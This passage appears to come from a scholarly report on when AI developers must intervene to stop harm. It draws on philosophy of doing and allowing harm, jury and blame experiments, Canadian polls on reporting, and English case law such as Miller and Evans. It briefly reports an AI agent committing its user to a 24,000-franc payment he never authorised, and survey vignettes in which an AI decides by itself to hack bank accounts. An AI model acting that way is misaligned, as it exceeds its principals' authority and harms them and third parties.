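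An agent can also do something that neither its user nor its developer chose. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao would have a court read the agent's log to find where it went beyond what the user had authorised. For an agent that drifts away from its instructions altogether, Yao draws on the rule that employers generally aren't liable for what employees do on business of their own. The comparison is imperfect because the employee can be held liable and an agent can't. Yao also applies strict product liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness), which could make the developer responsible.

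### When the free act was the danger all along

Honoré defends the rule about free acts by arguing that people would lose their sense of who they are if they had to share their successes and failures with everybody who made them possible. Without the rule, a student's exam result would belong equally to her parents, her doctor and whoever paid her grant.

*Causation in the Law* sets out the conditions that courts attach to the rule. The later person must act voluntarily and without coercion, and must usually intend harm. He must be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and people who are insane. His motive must not have come from the earlier person. A developer can show fairly easily that these conditions are met if its user arrived with a finished plan and wanted help with it. It will struggle to show this if the chatbot spent weeks encouraging the plan, or if the user was a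 child or was losing touch with reality.

The rule can lead to odd results even when the later act is fully free. Suppose a house-sitter goes out and leaves the front door open, and a burglar steals the silver. The house-sitter can hardly say that the theft had nothing to do with her, since front doors have locks because some people freely choose to steal. If a thief's free choice always excused whoever left the door open, nobody could ever be at fault for failing to lock up.

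Developers install safeguards against helping people make weapons for much the same reason that people install locks, which is that some people will choose to do harm. A developer therefore can't treat a user's choice to attack people as an unrelated event. Many legal writers account for this by asking whether the harm was "within the risk" that made the earlier conduct wrong. Honoré warns that the answer then depends heavily on how one describes the risk, since falling into a canal and being pushed into it could count as one risk or two.

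The test also limits responsibility. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) discusses an English case in which an unlicensed, uninsured man was driving carefully when a driver high on heroin swerved into his path and died. The Supreme Court held that the unlicensed man hadn't caused the death, because nothing was wrong with his driving. Similarly, a developer that failed to block bomb-making instructions isn't responsible for a bombing merely because the bomber used its chatbot to correct the spelling of a threat.

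Hart and Honoré's defenders can reply that the house-sitter didn't cause the theft but is responsible for giving the thief his opportunity, which Honoré accepts as a separate ground of responsibility. If so, much of the dispute is about the word "cause". On either account she ought to have locked the door, and if she remembers halfway down the street that she didn't, she ought to go back.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg preferred a different rule. On his view, the more expectable somebody's reaction is, the less it does to cut the earlier person off from the result, even if the reaction is voluntary. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends this with the case of a woman who threw acid over her former lover so that nobody else would want him. Later, in constant pain and with no hope of recovery, he asked doctors in Belgium for euthanasia. His decision was deliberate and informed, but the attack had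 given him so strong a reason to die that his death seems to belong to her as well as to him. (The jury at her trial didn't convict her of murder, so the intuition isn't universal.)

"Expectable" can refer to what people in general do, or to what a particular person was likely to do given what the person who acted earlier knew about him. The general sense is too broad, because somebody among hundreds of millions of users will misuse almost anything. It would make knife manufacturers responsible for stabbings. The particular sense is more useful for deciding when a developer must step in, since a user's attack becomes expectable once the developer's staff have read his threats.

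A rule about intervening acts is for assigning responsibility after the harm has happened. While the user is still typing, he hasn't attacked anyone, and that he would be acting freely is no reason to let him attack.

### Enabling harm and taking away a safety net

Giving a criminal instructions seems worse than failing to stop him, but not quite the same as committing the crime. In a 2016 book on global poverty, the philosophers Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland proposed a third category for such cases.

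Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains their proposal with the example of a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill at the bottom, she does harm, because a complete causal process runs from her action to his injury. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If a rock is already in place to stop the cart and Sue removes it, her action is relevant to Bill's injury, but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill. Barry and Øverland call this enabling harm.

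They hold that an enabler must sacrifice more to protect the victim than someone who merely allowed the harm, but less than someone who did it. Enablers owe more than allowers, they argue, because enablers, like doers, "give rise to cost". In their example, Bill would have been fine if Sue had never been on the hill. They require the most of doers because doers have more control over whether they give rise to cost.

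Philosophers disagree about whether removing a barrier to harm counts as killing or letting die, because similar cases prompt different judgments. In one of Jeff McMahan's examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and an enemy pulls the net away. This looks like killing. In another, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give a tenth of his income to save lives in a poor village, so he telephones to stop the payment. This looks like letting people die, although he too has removed something that would have saved them.

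McMahan argues that someone who removes a barrier to harm merely allows the harm, rather than does it, if he provided the barrier himself and it either needed further effort from him or wasn't yet working. By this test, a developer that switched off its chatbot's suicide filter to save money would merely be allowing harm, because it provided the filter and had to keep maintaining it.

Turning off a hosted chatbot's filter can't count as merely allowing harm, because the threat comes from the developer's own model. Samuel Rickless counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, but he makes an exception for someone who opens the trapdoor of a gallows, since no threat to the prisoner was under way until then. A chatbot that starts giving lethal advice when its filter is turned off is closer to the gallows than to a burning building, where the threat is already under way.

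Ownership also matters. In another of Woollard's boulder cases, a parked car is shielding Victor. Woollard thinks Bob allows Victor's death if he drives away in his own car, but kills Victor if he takes Victor's car. On this view, a developer that quietly removed parental controls a family had paid for would be doing harm to the child those controls protected. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, replies that taking Victor's car is just a much worse way of enabling harm. On either view, the developer has to leave the controls on.

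Barry and Øverland's account of complete causal processes is hard to apply to software because they explain it with physical examples, in which energy passes to the victim or somebody releases it. Woollard objects that a bank transfer or a registrar's words at a wedding can also bring something about through an unbroken sequence. Chatbots affect people through words, so it remains unclear whether one that persuades a user to starve does harm or enables it.

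The attacker is an easier case. Barry counts selling arms to a dictator who terrorises his people as enabling, and thinks that knowingly providing the means of harm is a particularly bad form of enabling. Instructions for a weapon are a means of harm, so a developer whose model supplies them is best described as an enabler. If it continues to serve a user after learning of his plans, it enables him knowingly. If it bans him and stays silent, it only allows what he does next, but its earlier help still gives it more reason to warn someone than a stranger would have. A developer that released open weights may have enabled an attack it can no longer stop, which leaves it with the duty to warn.

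Developers often reply that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. Barry's example of a polluted river suggests that this reduces the developer's responsibility without removing it. Ten people separately dump waste upstream of Sally, who dies, although any five loads would have killed her. None of the ten made a difference, but it would be absurd if all of them could therefore refuse to compensate her family. Barry accepts, however, that someone who knows her load will make no difference may dump it if that saves two other people. A developer could similarly point to the benefits of a model that teaches ordinary chemistry. It couldn't use this defence for a model that saved an attacker months of work, because that model did make a difference.

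### Is anyone responsible for what a learning machine does?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it or at least predict its behaviour.
2. Once a machine has learned and adapted beyond its original programming, its manufacturer and operator can't predict what it will do.
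3. So neither of them is responsible for what it then does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can bear blame.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that when a weapon picks the wrong target, a programmer who warned the army of its limits isn't to blame, nor is a commander who didn't choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a robot. Because he held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is answerable for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

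One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because people can be responsible for what a machine does without predicting it exactly. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares a language model to a die. The maker of a fair die can't say which number will come up next, but chose how many sides it has. If a certain run of throws would injure people and has a known 0.01 per cent chance of happening, the maker can't call the injury unpredictable. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people a week. Many of them may have been ill before they used ChatGPT. A company that knows the rate knows that these people exist, even though nobody could have named them in advance.

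This answers premise 2 for kinds of harm that a developer could foresee. Yao objects that it doesn't settle how to divide the fault, because a user and a developer may both have been able to foresee that kind of harm.

Another reply is that responsibility is shared. Hilbert divides it into five layers: choosing the system's objective, training it, deploying it in a product, prompting it, and looking after it once it is in use. At each layer, a court would ask who made an intentional choice, whether that choice contributed to a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. For example, a chatbot might search the web for a school's floor plan and nearby gun shops without connecting these requests to the user's earlier question about a school shooting, because the designer of the chat product had cut its memory between turns. Hilbert would shift responsibility towards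 that designer and away from the developer of the underlying model.

The proposal is less clear about who must act after release. Hilbert's table assigns the layer of continuing care to users and operators. But Hilbert also wants AI developers to put more resources into care after deployment, and compares companies to parents who must supervise their child after learning that the child is bullying others online. The obvious way to reconcile these is to treat a developer that hosts its model as an operator. The layers imply that each party bears a share of the cost in proportion to its contribution, but they set no fixed limit on that cost.

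Responsibility can be divided into shares for compensation, but not for stopping harm in an emergency. A company that is 30 per cent responsible for a dangerous chatbot can pay 30 per cent of the damages. But if it is the only one that can turn the chatbot off, it has to do so completely, before any dispute over who pays is settled.

People might also fill the gap by taking responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior figure could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Insurers and employers already bear risks for things they didn't do. But agreeing to pay doesn't make someone blameworthy, and an executive who volunteers to take the blame for an unforeseeable accident may be brave or may just be a paid scapegoat. Still, the arrangement gives victims someone to turn to, and it gives that person a strong reason to prevent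 the next accident.

Even if all these replies fail and nobody is to blame for the first injury an AI system causes, someone may still have a duty to prevent the second. The argument for a responsibility gap depends on what people could predict beforehand, and after the first injury the developer knows that its system can cause this harm. Like the woman who mistook arsenic for sugar, the developer may be blameless so far, but it would be to blame if it ignored that first report.

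Losing control of a system would do more to defeat a developer's duty to intervene than being blameless would, because even a developer who is fully to blame may be unable to stop an escaped agent.

### Control, profit, knowledge and reliance

A developer might have a duty to act even if it neither did nor enabled the harm, most obviously because it can stop the harm. Honoré mentions the legal economist Richard Posner's proposal to put responsibility on whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply. That is usually the developer for a hosted chatbot, but it may be the app's maker for an app built on somebody else's model.

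But control alone gives a developer no greater duty than a stranger who is able to help. Barry asks strangers to accept moderate burdens for people in severe need, so a developer would have to close an account or undo an update, but probably not give up a whole business. Control is also too broad a basis for the developer's duty, because the electricity company could stop a dangerous chatbot by cutting off the data centre, and hardly anyone thinks it has the same duty.

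Profit is a better guide to who should pay than to who should act. It seems to strengthen the case for a duty to intervene, because a company that makes money from a dangerous system ought to spend some of it on safety. But Barry thinks that people who exploit a need they didn't create have weaker responsibilities than people who did or enabled the harm, though they still wrong the person they exploit. Investors might owe back what they earned from a harmful product, but they can't repair it. A charity that gave a model away would have just as much reason to fix it as a company that sold the same model.

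The duty to warn falls on whoever knows about the danger. If only one company has read a user's threats, it can't assume that somebody else will call the police. A warning takes the company little effort, and most of the burden falls on the people it reports. Suppose that 100 of a million users are dangerous, and that a filter catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 9,999 harmless people, about 111 for every dangerous one it catches. At that rate, it may be acceptable for an employee to read the flagged conversations, but the company needs better evidence before it sends the police to a user's door.

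Reliance can support a duty to look for harm even when a company would rather not know, because the company may have encouraged people to count on it to look. A company that designs a chatbot to seem caring and wants people to confide in it has invited them to lower their guard. The duty falls on whoever encouraged the reliance, which may be the app's maker. It grows with users' dependence, so the maker of a companion app owes more than the maker of a calculator. But this argument covers only people who relied on the company, and someone whose stalker gets help from a chatbot may never have heard of the company that runs it.

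### A fiduciary duty to find out about harm

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, derives a stronger duty from control and reliance together. Fiduciaries, such as trustees, exercise judgement on behalf of people who can't adequately protect themselves, and mustn't put their own interests first. Lange argues that the developers of hosted assistants are often in this position. They control features that affect users' mental health, time and attention. Users can't check what the developers are doing, and come to depend on an assistant over months of use.

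Power over someone isn't enough to make a relationship fiduciary, since employers have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange thinks the relationship also requires an undertaking to act in the other person's interest. A developer gives that undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as being on the user's side, even if the developer denies it in the terms of service.

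Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour from this. The duty of care includes a duty to find out. Someone who reads a conversation one exchange at a time may not notice that it has been drifting into delusion for months, but the developer could detect the pattern across many users. If the developer could have found the pattern and didn't, Lange considers it in breach even if nobody could have prevented the harm. On this view, a company cannot avoid a duty by not looking.

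The duties fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the system, and companies that share control share the duties. A developer only has to do a reasonable amount of monitoring, but Lange doesn't think it alone should decide what is reasonable. Outsiders with no commercial ties to the developer should be able to examine its monitoring and cost estimates, and publish what they find. Loyalty can require much more. If a company's interest in keeping people engaged distorts its decisions about their welfare, and it can't remove or neutralise that conflict, it must stop the activity that creates it.

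The most serious objection is that a duty to find out about harms requires developers to monitor their users. Lange accepts that monitoring gives developers more power over users. In his view, a developer may choose a design that protects privacy even if some harms then go unnoticed, but it may not choose the same design in order to stay ignorant of them. This distinction depends on the developer's reasons, and companies often have both. Lange wants companies to document how they monitor and intervene so that outsiders can review those reasons, but this works only if the companies keep honest records.

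It is also debatable whether a friendly manner amounts to an undertaking. The idea is convincing for a companion app that tells lonely people it cares about them. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, although Lange thinks such an assistant can qualify if someone uses it for months and entrusts it with enough personal information.

The other duties Lange describes can conflict with intervening. Suppose a developer makes its assistant argue with users more often because it believes this is good for them. Lange says this breaches good faith, even if the developer is right, because users never authorised the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. Lange exempts revisions that prevent abuse or protect children and third parties, but requires special justification for those based only on the developer's view of its users' welfare. This is a sensible check on companies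 that want to improve people's characters. But when a chatbot is worsening someone's psychosis, the danger should be enough to justify intervening without the user's permission.

Candour requires developers to give notice before important changes. Lange cites research on Replika, a companion app, which found that the share of posts about mental health in its user community rose roughly fivefold after an unannounced update. Sudden changes can evidently hurt people who have grown attached to a chatbot, so a developer that has time should warn them. In an emergency, the developer may have to act first and explain the change the same day.

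Lange's proposal doesn't necessarily extend to open-weight models that people run themselves, and the duties it describes are owed to users. A duty to a stranger whom a user threatens would need a different basis, such as the developer's part in enabling the threat or the fact that nobody else knows about it.

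## Experiments and surveys on blame for failing to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about doing and allowing harm test their principles against their own intuitions and invite readers to share those intuitions. For example, Hanna and Unruh find it obvious that the poisoner must go back to the teapot before helping strangers. If most people disagreed, the philosophers might still be right, but they would have to explain why so many people don't share their intuition.

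### Acts and omissions

Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for the tendency to judge harmful omissions less severely than harmful acts. The word "bias" implies that the tendency is a mistake, which defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing would deny.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) pools 49 results from 21 samples. On average, acts and omissions differed by 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person judging an act is harsher than about two thirds of the people judging an omission. The difference was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, but the difference survived most corrections for this. Its size may depend on whether the person's role carried a responsibility, which would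 matter a great deal for developers, but there are too few studies to be sure.

People may be lenient about omissions because they think that someone who did nothing didn't cause the harm. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mainly through judgements about what caused the harm. If so, people may be more lenient towards a company that bans a threatening user and tells no one than towards one that leaves a dangerous chatbot running.

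These intuitions might also depend on wording. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which the encyclopedia describes, people chose between treatments for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that one treatment would certainly save 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When told that 400 people would die under the same treatment, only 22 per cent chose it. Some philosophers suspect that the intuition about doing and allowing is just this dislike of losses, since killing someone looks like a loss and failing to save them looks like a missed gain.

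The philosopher Frances Kamm replies with a case in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before poisonous snakes overrun the town, and a healthy person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run that person over. Wording also has a smaller effect than the famous example suggests. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Describing the same choice in positive rather than negative terms shifted moral judgements by half a standard deviation, or 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias.

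Colombo (2018), in *The doing/allowing distinction*, argues that such evidence can't settle whether the distinction matters morally. In later work, summarised in the encyclopedia, Colombo treats the distinction as a rule of thumb that is reliable in standard cases but less so in unusual or sketchily described ones. It may therefore be less reliable for a company whose software talks to millions of strangers at once, which is an unusual case.

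### When blame comes first

Whether people see someone as doing harm or allowing it may also depend partly on whether they think the person behaved badly. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (*Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, 2008) report two experiments in which people were more likely to see morally bad behaviour as doing than as allowing.

This is awkward for the argument that a developer is seriously at fault because leaving a dangerous chatbot running counts as doing harm. If people call it "doing" because they already think the developer is at fault, the argument is circular. Its defenders need another reason to call it doing harm, such as Foot's idea of sustaining a harmful sequence.

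The classification may not matter much to people's verdicts, because they seem able to condemn an act without first deciding what kind of act it is. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments* that an agent's intentions affected whether people judged an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing.

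### Is enabling a separate category?

*Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, 2014) reports three experiments that tested Barry and Øverland's theory that enabling harm is a third category, between doing and allowing harm. Each experiment used 240 American users of MTurk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person read one of eight short stories about a cart on a hill, so about 30 people judged each story.

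In every story the cart injures Tom, and John either pushes it, fails to stop it with a rock, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from escaping. In half of the stories John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily behave differently. In the other half he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to. The first group chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", the second could also choose "enabling harm", and the third rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom. In each cell below, the first figure is for the stories in which John knows and the second is for those in which he doesn't.

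| What John does | "Doing", given two choices | "Enabling", given three choices | Should compensate Tom (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.17 / 4.87 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.00 / 2.60 |
| Removes the rock | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.87 / 2.50 |
| Fails to stop the cart | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.27 / 2.63 |

When people had only two choices, they disagreed most about the two middle cases, and many chose "enabling" once it was available. Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling is a category of its own. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because 53 per cent also chose "enabling" when John pushed the cart without knowing about Tom. Nothing stood between his push and Tom's injury, so on their theory he did harm. Some people probably used "enabling" as a gentler word for doing harm innocently. When John knowingly removed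 the rock, the answers split almost evenly among the three categories.

The compensation ratings are more useful for thinking about developers. Enablers fell between doers and allowers only when the knowing and unknowing versions of each story were averaged. Participants wanted John to pay almost as much for knowingly removing the rock as for knowingly pushing the cart, and about as little for unknowingly removing the rock as for unknowingly failing to stop the cart. Similarly, if a developer's model helped a criminal, most people might want the developer to pay little if it couldn't have known and a great deal if it knew.

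When people judged whether John should pay afterwards, the John who pushed the cart innocently scored 4.87, slightly more than the 4.27 for the John who knowingly stood by. With 30 people per story, the difference could be chance. Still, people didn't treat the innocent pusher as a mere bystander, which fits Unruh's view of the blameless poisoner. But someone can owe compensation for an accident he had no chance to stop.

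Barry and colleagues didn't include a case in which John pushes the cart innocently, then sees Tom and lets the cart roll. A developer that learns after release that its system is hurting people is in the same position, and psychologists seem to have hardly tested such cases. An easy experiment would have every participant read that John sees Tom and could stop the cart with a rock, and would vary only who set the cart rolling. If people share the philosophers' intuition about the teapot, they should expect more of John when he pushed the cart himself.

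### Blaming the user, the developer or the machine

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. In every scenario someone hacks into bank accounts, and participants rate each party from 0 to 100 on several scales, including blame and how far it caused the losses.

In the first experiment, 50 participants considered a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to rob a bank. On average, they gave the AI a blame score of 78 and the user 45. The second experiment, with a little over 50 people per version, varied who chose the crime. When the user ordered hacking, the user's blame score was 87 and the AI's was 47. When the AI chose the method, the scores were 74 for the AI and 50 for the user, and they barely changed when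 the AI chose the goal as well.

The third experiment, with 160 people, swapped the roles, so that an AI told a man only to make money and he decided to rob the bank. People readily blamed an AI that made the same decision, giving it 74 for blame, but they blamed the man much more, giving him about 94.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the analysis, added a developer. In one version, a criminal orders the hacking, and the developer knows from its own tests that the model could help attack banks but releases it anyway to beat its competitors. Participants rated the criminal's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, the user asks only for money and goes shopping while the AI robs the bank, and the developer has failed to test the model properly. Here participants thought the developer and the AI had caused the losses to a similar degree.

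Adding the developer reduced the user's scores, significantly so in the shopping version, but hardly changed the AI's. The scores didn't have to add up to 100, so scoring the developer didn't require lowering the user's scores. In the shopping version, the user's scores fell even though the user was now also at fault for not supervising the system, as the developer expected users to do. People seem to divide blame among the humans and judge the AI separately.

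Participants gave similar scores for cause and blame to the developer that ignored its tests and the developer that skipped them. They apparently saw ignorance as a poor excuse for a company that could have found out, which is roughly Lange's view. But the two stories also had different users, which may have affected the scores. In both stories the developer's mistake came before release, so the experiment doesn't show what people would think of a careful developer that ignored a warning a month after release.

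The last experiment, again with 160 people, divided the AI into a language model that planned the robbery and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, participants rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 from other participants who had read about a single system. They rated the tool's blame at 79 and the language model's at 70. If jurors react the same way, a developer whose model runs inside another firm's product could still expect plenty of blame.

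### Mock jurors

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm, involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the AI itself and its "deployer", the company that runs it. (The study doesn't separate the deployer from the developer of the underlying model, on the ground that the two companies can settle their shares by contract.)

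Of the 190 people whose answers passed the checks on both stories, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had started with the same division of the manuscript case: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, which gave the deployer 47 per cent. The third gave the victim 25 per cent, the user 45 and the deployer 30, less than the deployer had before.

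In 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was proportional rescaling like the second juror's, but 27 per cent went further. In most American states, a victim's share of the fault reduces the damages, and a large enough share can eliminate them. So a defence that blames the AI could save a company money even though the AI can't be a defendant.

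Nguyen and colleagues want negligent deployers and users to be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the whole award, minus the victim's own share, from either of them. Jurors might invent a little fault for the richer company so that the victim gets paid. When the researchers explained this rule or others with similar thresholds, participants moved across the relevant threshold in 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among people who learned only about proportional rules. Probably few jurors would bend the facts to change the award, although participants who crossed a threshold tended to give a new reason and not mention the money.

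Real jurors hear lawyers and argue with one another, and they may bring other attitudes to a case against a company. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of people who sued corporations. These attitudes could help or hurt a developer facing a jury.

Predicting how jurors will assign blame doesn't establish what a developer owes. More than a third of these participants assigned fault to a machine that can't pay compensation or feel remorse, but their agreement doesn't make the machine accountable. Participants also know from the start that someone was hurt, whereas a developer reading a flagged conversation has to decide what to do without knowing how it will end. Even if people turned out to be lenient towards companies that ignore such warnings, popular opinion wouldn't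 excuse a company that could have prevented a death by changing a setting.

### What the public wants companies to report

Public opinion is a better guide to what laws people would accept. Most of the available surveys are from Canada, where the question became urgent after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. OpenAI had banned the suspect seven months earlier. In March 2026 the Angus Reid Institute (2026) found that 32 per cent of Canadians wanted to require AI companies to report user activity to the authorities if it was "potentially illegal", and another 45 per cent wanted to require this only if the activity was illegal.

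Together, 77 per cent favour some duty to report. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) describes a survey by The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, in which 77 per cent also supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected violence. Its respondents were subscribers who chose to answer, so the result is weak evidence of what Canadians in general think.

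The split between the two reporting rules in the Angus Reid survey matters more than the total. Someone who describes a violent fantasy to a chatbot may have broken no law, so the more popular rule, which covers illegal activity, might not require a report until it was too late. It would also leave the company to judge what is illegal. The broader rule would catch a larger number of dangerous people, but neither percentage measures how many mistaken reports the public would accept.

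Canadians were worried about chatbots before the shooting. In *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots*, Lavigne, Hayes and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,454 people and found that more than 70 per cent were concerned about every major risk listed, including misinformation (81 per cent) and violations of privacy (79 per cent). Respondents held AI companies accountable. The observatory of the Centre for Media, Technology, and Democracy (2026) ran the survey from November 28 to December 7, 2025, about two months before the attack. The concern about privacy is a reason for caution about the reporting polls, because a company must examine conversations before it can report them.

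Developers also can't infer from public support for reporting dangerous users whether the public would want them to withdraw a harmful model. Withdrawal takes the model away from everyone who relies on it, whereas a police report affects one user. A useful survey would have to mention this loss of access in the question.

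## Court decisions on people who create a danger

Judges have decided several cases in which someone innocently created a danger, noticed it and did nothing. None of the cases involved software, and the English and German ones were mostly criminal, whereas most people who sue developers want compensation. But the judges had to explain why the defendant couldn't rely on the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger. A court that wanted to hold an AI developer responsible for doing nothing would need a similar explanation.

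### The mattress fire

The best-known English decision is the House of Lords' *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), usually called *Miller*, in which Lord Diplock gave the judgment. Miller, who had been sleeping in an empty house, told the police that he had come back from an evening's drinking, lain down on his mattress with a cigarette and fallen asleep. He said he woke to find the mattress on fire and, having nothing to put it out with, went into the next room and went back to sleep. The fire spread through the house. A jury convicted him of arson, and he got six months in prison.

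Ziff (1984) explains in *A Comment on R. v. Miller* that the difficulty was timing. A crime normally needs a guilty act and a guilty state of mind at the same moment, so that an accident doesn't become a crime because the person who caused it is glad about it afterwards. Miller was asleep when he set fire to the mattress, and once he was awake and reckless, he only moved to another room.

The trial judge in *R v Miller* told the jury that anyone who creates a dangerous situation, even by accident, has a duty to do something about it. The House of Lords upheld the conviction. Lord Diplock saw no good reason why it should matter when a person realises he has created a risk, as long as he can still do something to prevent or reduce the damage. According to *Regina v Miller*, a short note on the case, he blamed the Latin term *actus reus* (guilty act) for the mistaken idea that doing nothing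 can't be a crime, because it makes people think of action.

The duty begins when the person becomes aware of the danger, and it requires only reasonable steps within their power. Miller said he had nothing to put the fire out with, but that didn't excuse him, because he could have called the fire brigade. A developer that can't repair a fault but can still warn people is in much the same position.

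Ziff also discusses *Green v Cross* (1910), which bears on how quickly a person has to act. A farmer found that he had caught a dog in a trap meant for vermin. He went to ask a neighbour whether the dog was his, came home, did some chores and only then told the police, who released it. The dog had been in the trap for two hours. The magistrates dismissed a charge of cruelty, but two of the three appeal judges sent the case back. One of them said that the farmer couldn't simply look on, and that whether he had done enough was a question of degree. Asking the neighbour seems sensible, but stopping to do chores is hard to defend. Similarly, a developer may need time to check that a report is genuine, but finishing a product launch would not justify a delay.

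### Continuing acts and new duties

The Court of Appeal had given a different reason for convicting Miller. It treated everything from lying down with the cigarette to leaving the room as a single act, which Miller adopted by ignoring the fire. This resembles the reasoning in *Fagan*, a 1968 case. *Criminal Law (Law Moderations)* (Watson, 2020) lists the full report of that case as reading for Oxford law students.

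A London policeman was showing Vincent Fagan where to park when Fagan stopped with a front wheel on the policeman's foot. The policeman told him to get off. Fagan swore and told him to wait. After several more requests, Fagan slowly reversed, leaving the policeman with a bruised toe. The magistrates couldn't tell whether he had driven onto the foot on purpose, but they were sure he had stayed there on purpose.

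Fagan argued that he had not committed an assault, because an assault requires an act and he had merely failed to move. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They held that driving onto the foot and staying there was one continuing act, which became an assault when Fagan decided to stay. They contrasted him with a motorist who accidentally runs someone over and then, wanting the victim to suffer, doesn't help. That motorist's act is over, even though its results continue. Mr Justice Bridge dissented. He thought that Fagan had behaved disgracefully but had done "precisely nothing" after the wheel came to rest, because the car stayed on the foot by its own weight.

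In *Miller*, Lord Diplock said it made no difference whether the court relied on a continuing act or on a duty to deal with the danger. He chose the duty mainly because it was easier to explain to a jury. Ziff thinks only the duty properly explains the result, since it would be absurd to say that Miller kept setting fire to the house for as long as it burned.

The choice matters more for AI developers. Running a dangerous hosted chatbot is like keeping the wheel on the foot in *Fagan*, but Bridge's objection is weaker here because the servers keep running. A developer that has published open weights is more like the motorist whose act is over, so only a duty to deal with the danger could make it liable for failing to act now.

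### When the victim takes the drug

Miller alone started his fire, whereas a developer can often point to a user who made their own choice. Two English cases about heroin deal with this problem, and *How Omissions Aren't Special* (Greasley, 2023) discusses them together.

In *Kennedy* (2007), the defendant filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that Kennedy hadn't caused the death, because the man's voluntary decision to inject himself was an intervening act.

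The second case is the Court of Appeal's *Evans, R v* (2009). Gemma Evans bought heroin and gave some to her half-sister Carly, who was 16 and had recently left custody, where she had gone through detoxification. Carly injected herself at their mother's house. Evans saw that Carly's lips had turned blue and that she couldn't respond to speech, and recognised the signs from an overdose of her own. Evans and their mother didn't call for help because they were afraid of getting into trouble. They put Carly to bed and slept in the same room, and she was dead by morning. A jury convicted both women of manslaughter by gross negligence, and Evans received four years in custody, according to Molloy, Bettinson and Williams (2009), in *Court of Appeal*.

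After *Kennedy*, the prosecution couldn't argue that Evans had killed her half-sister by supplying the heroin, so it relied entirely on her failure to call for help. The trial judge had told the jury that supplying the heroin could create a duty to act, but that being a half-sister didn't create one by itself, and neither did the small things Evans had done to look after Carly that night. The Court of Appeal agreed and held that people who have "created or contributed to" a situation normally have to take reasonable steps to save the other person's life once they know, or ought to know, that the situation has become life-threatening.

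Supplying a system can oblige a developer to act even when a user's free choice means that supplying it did not cause the harm. This is the best answer in the cases to a developer that blames its user.

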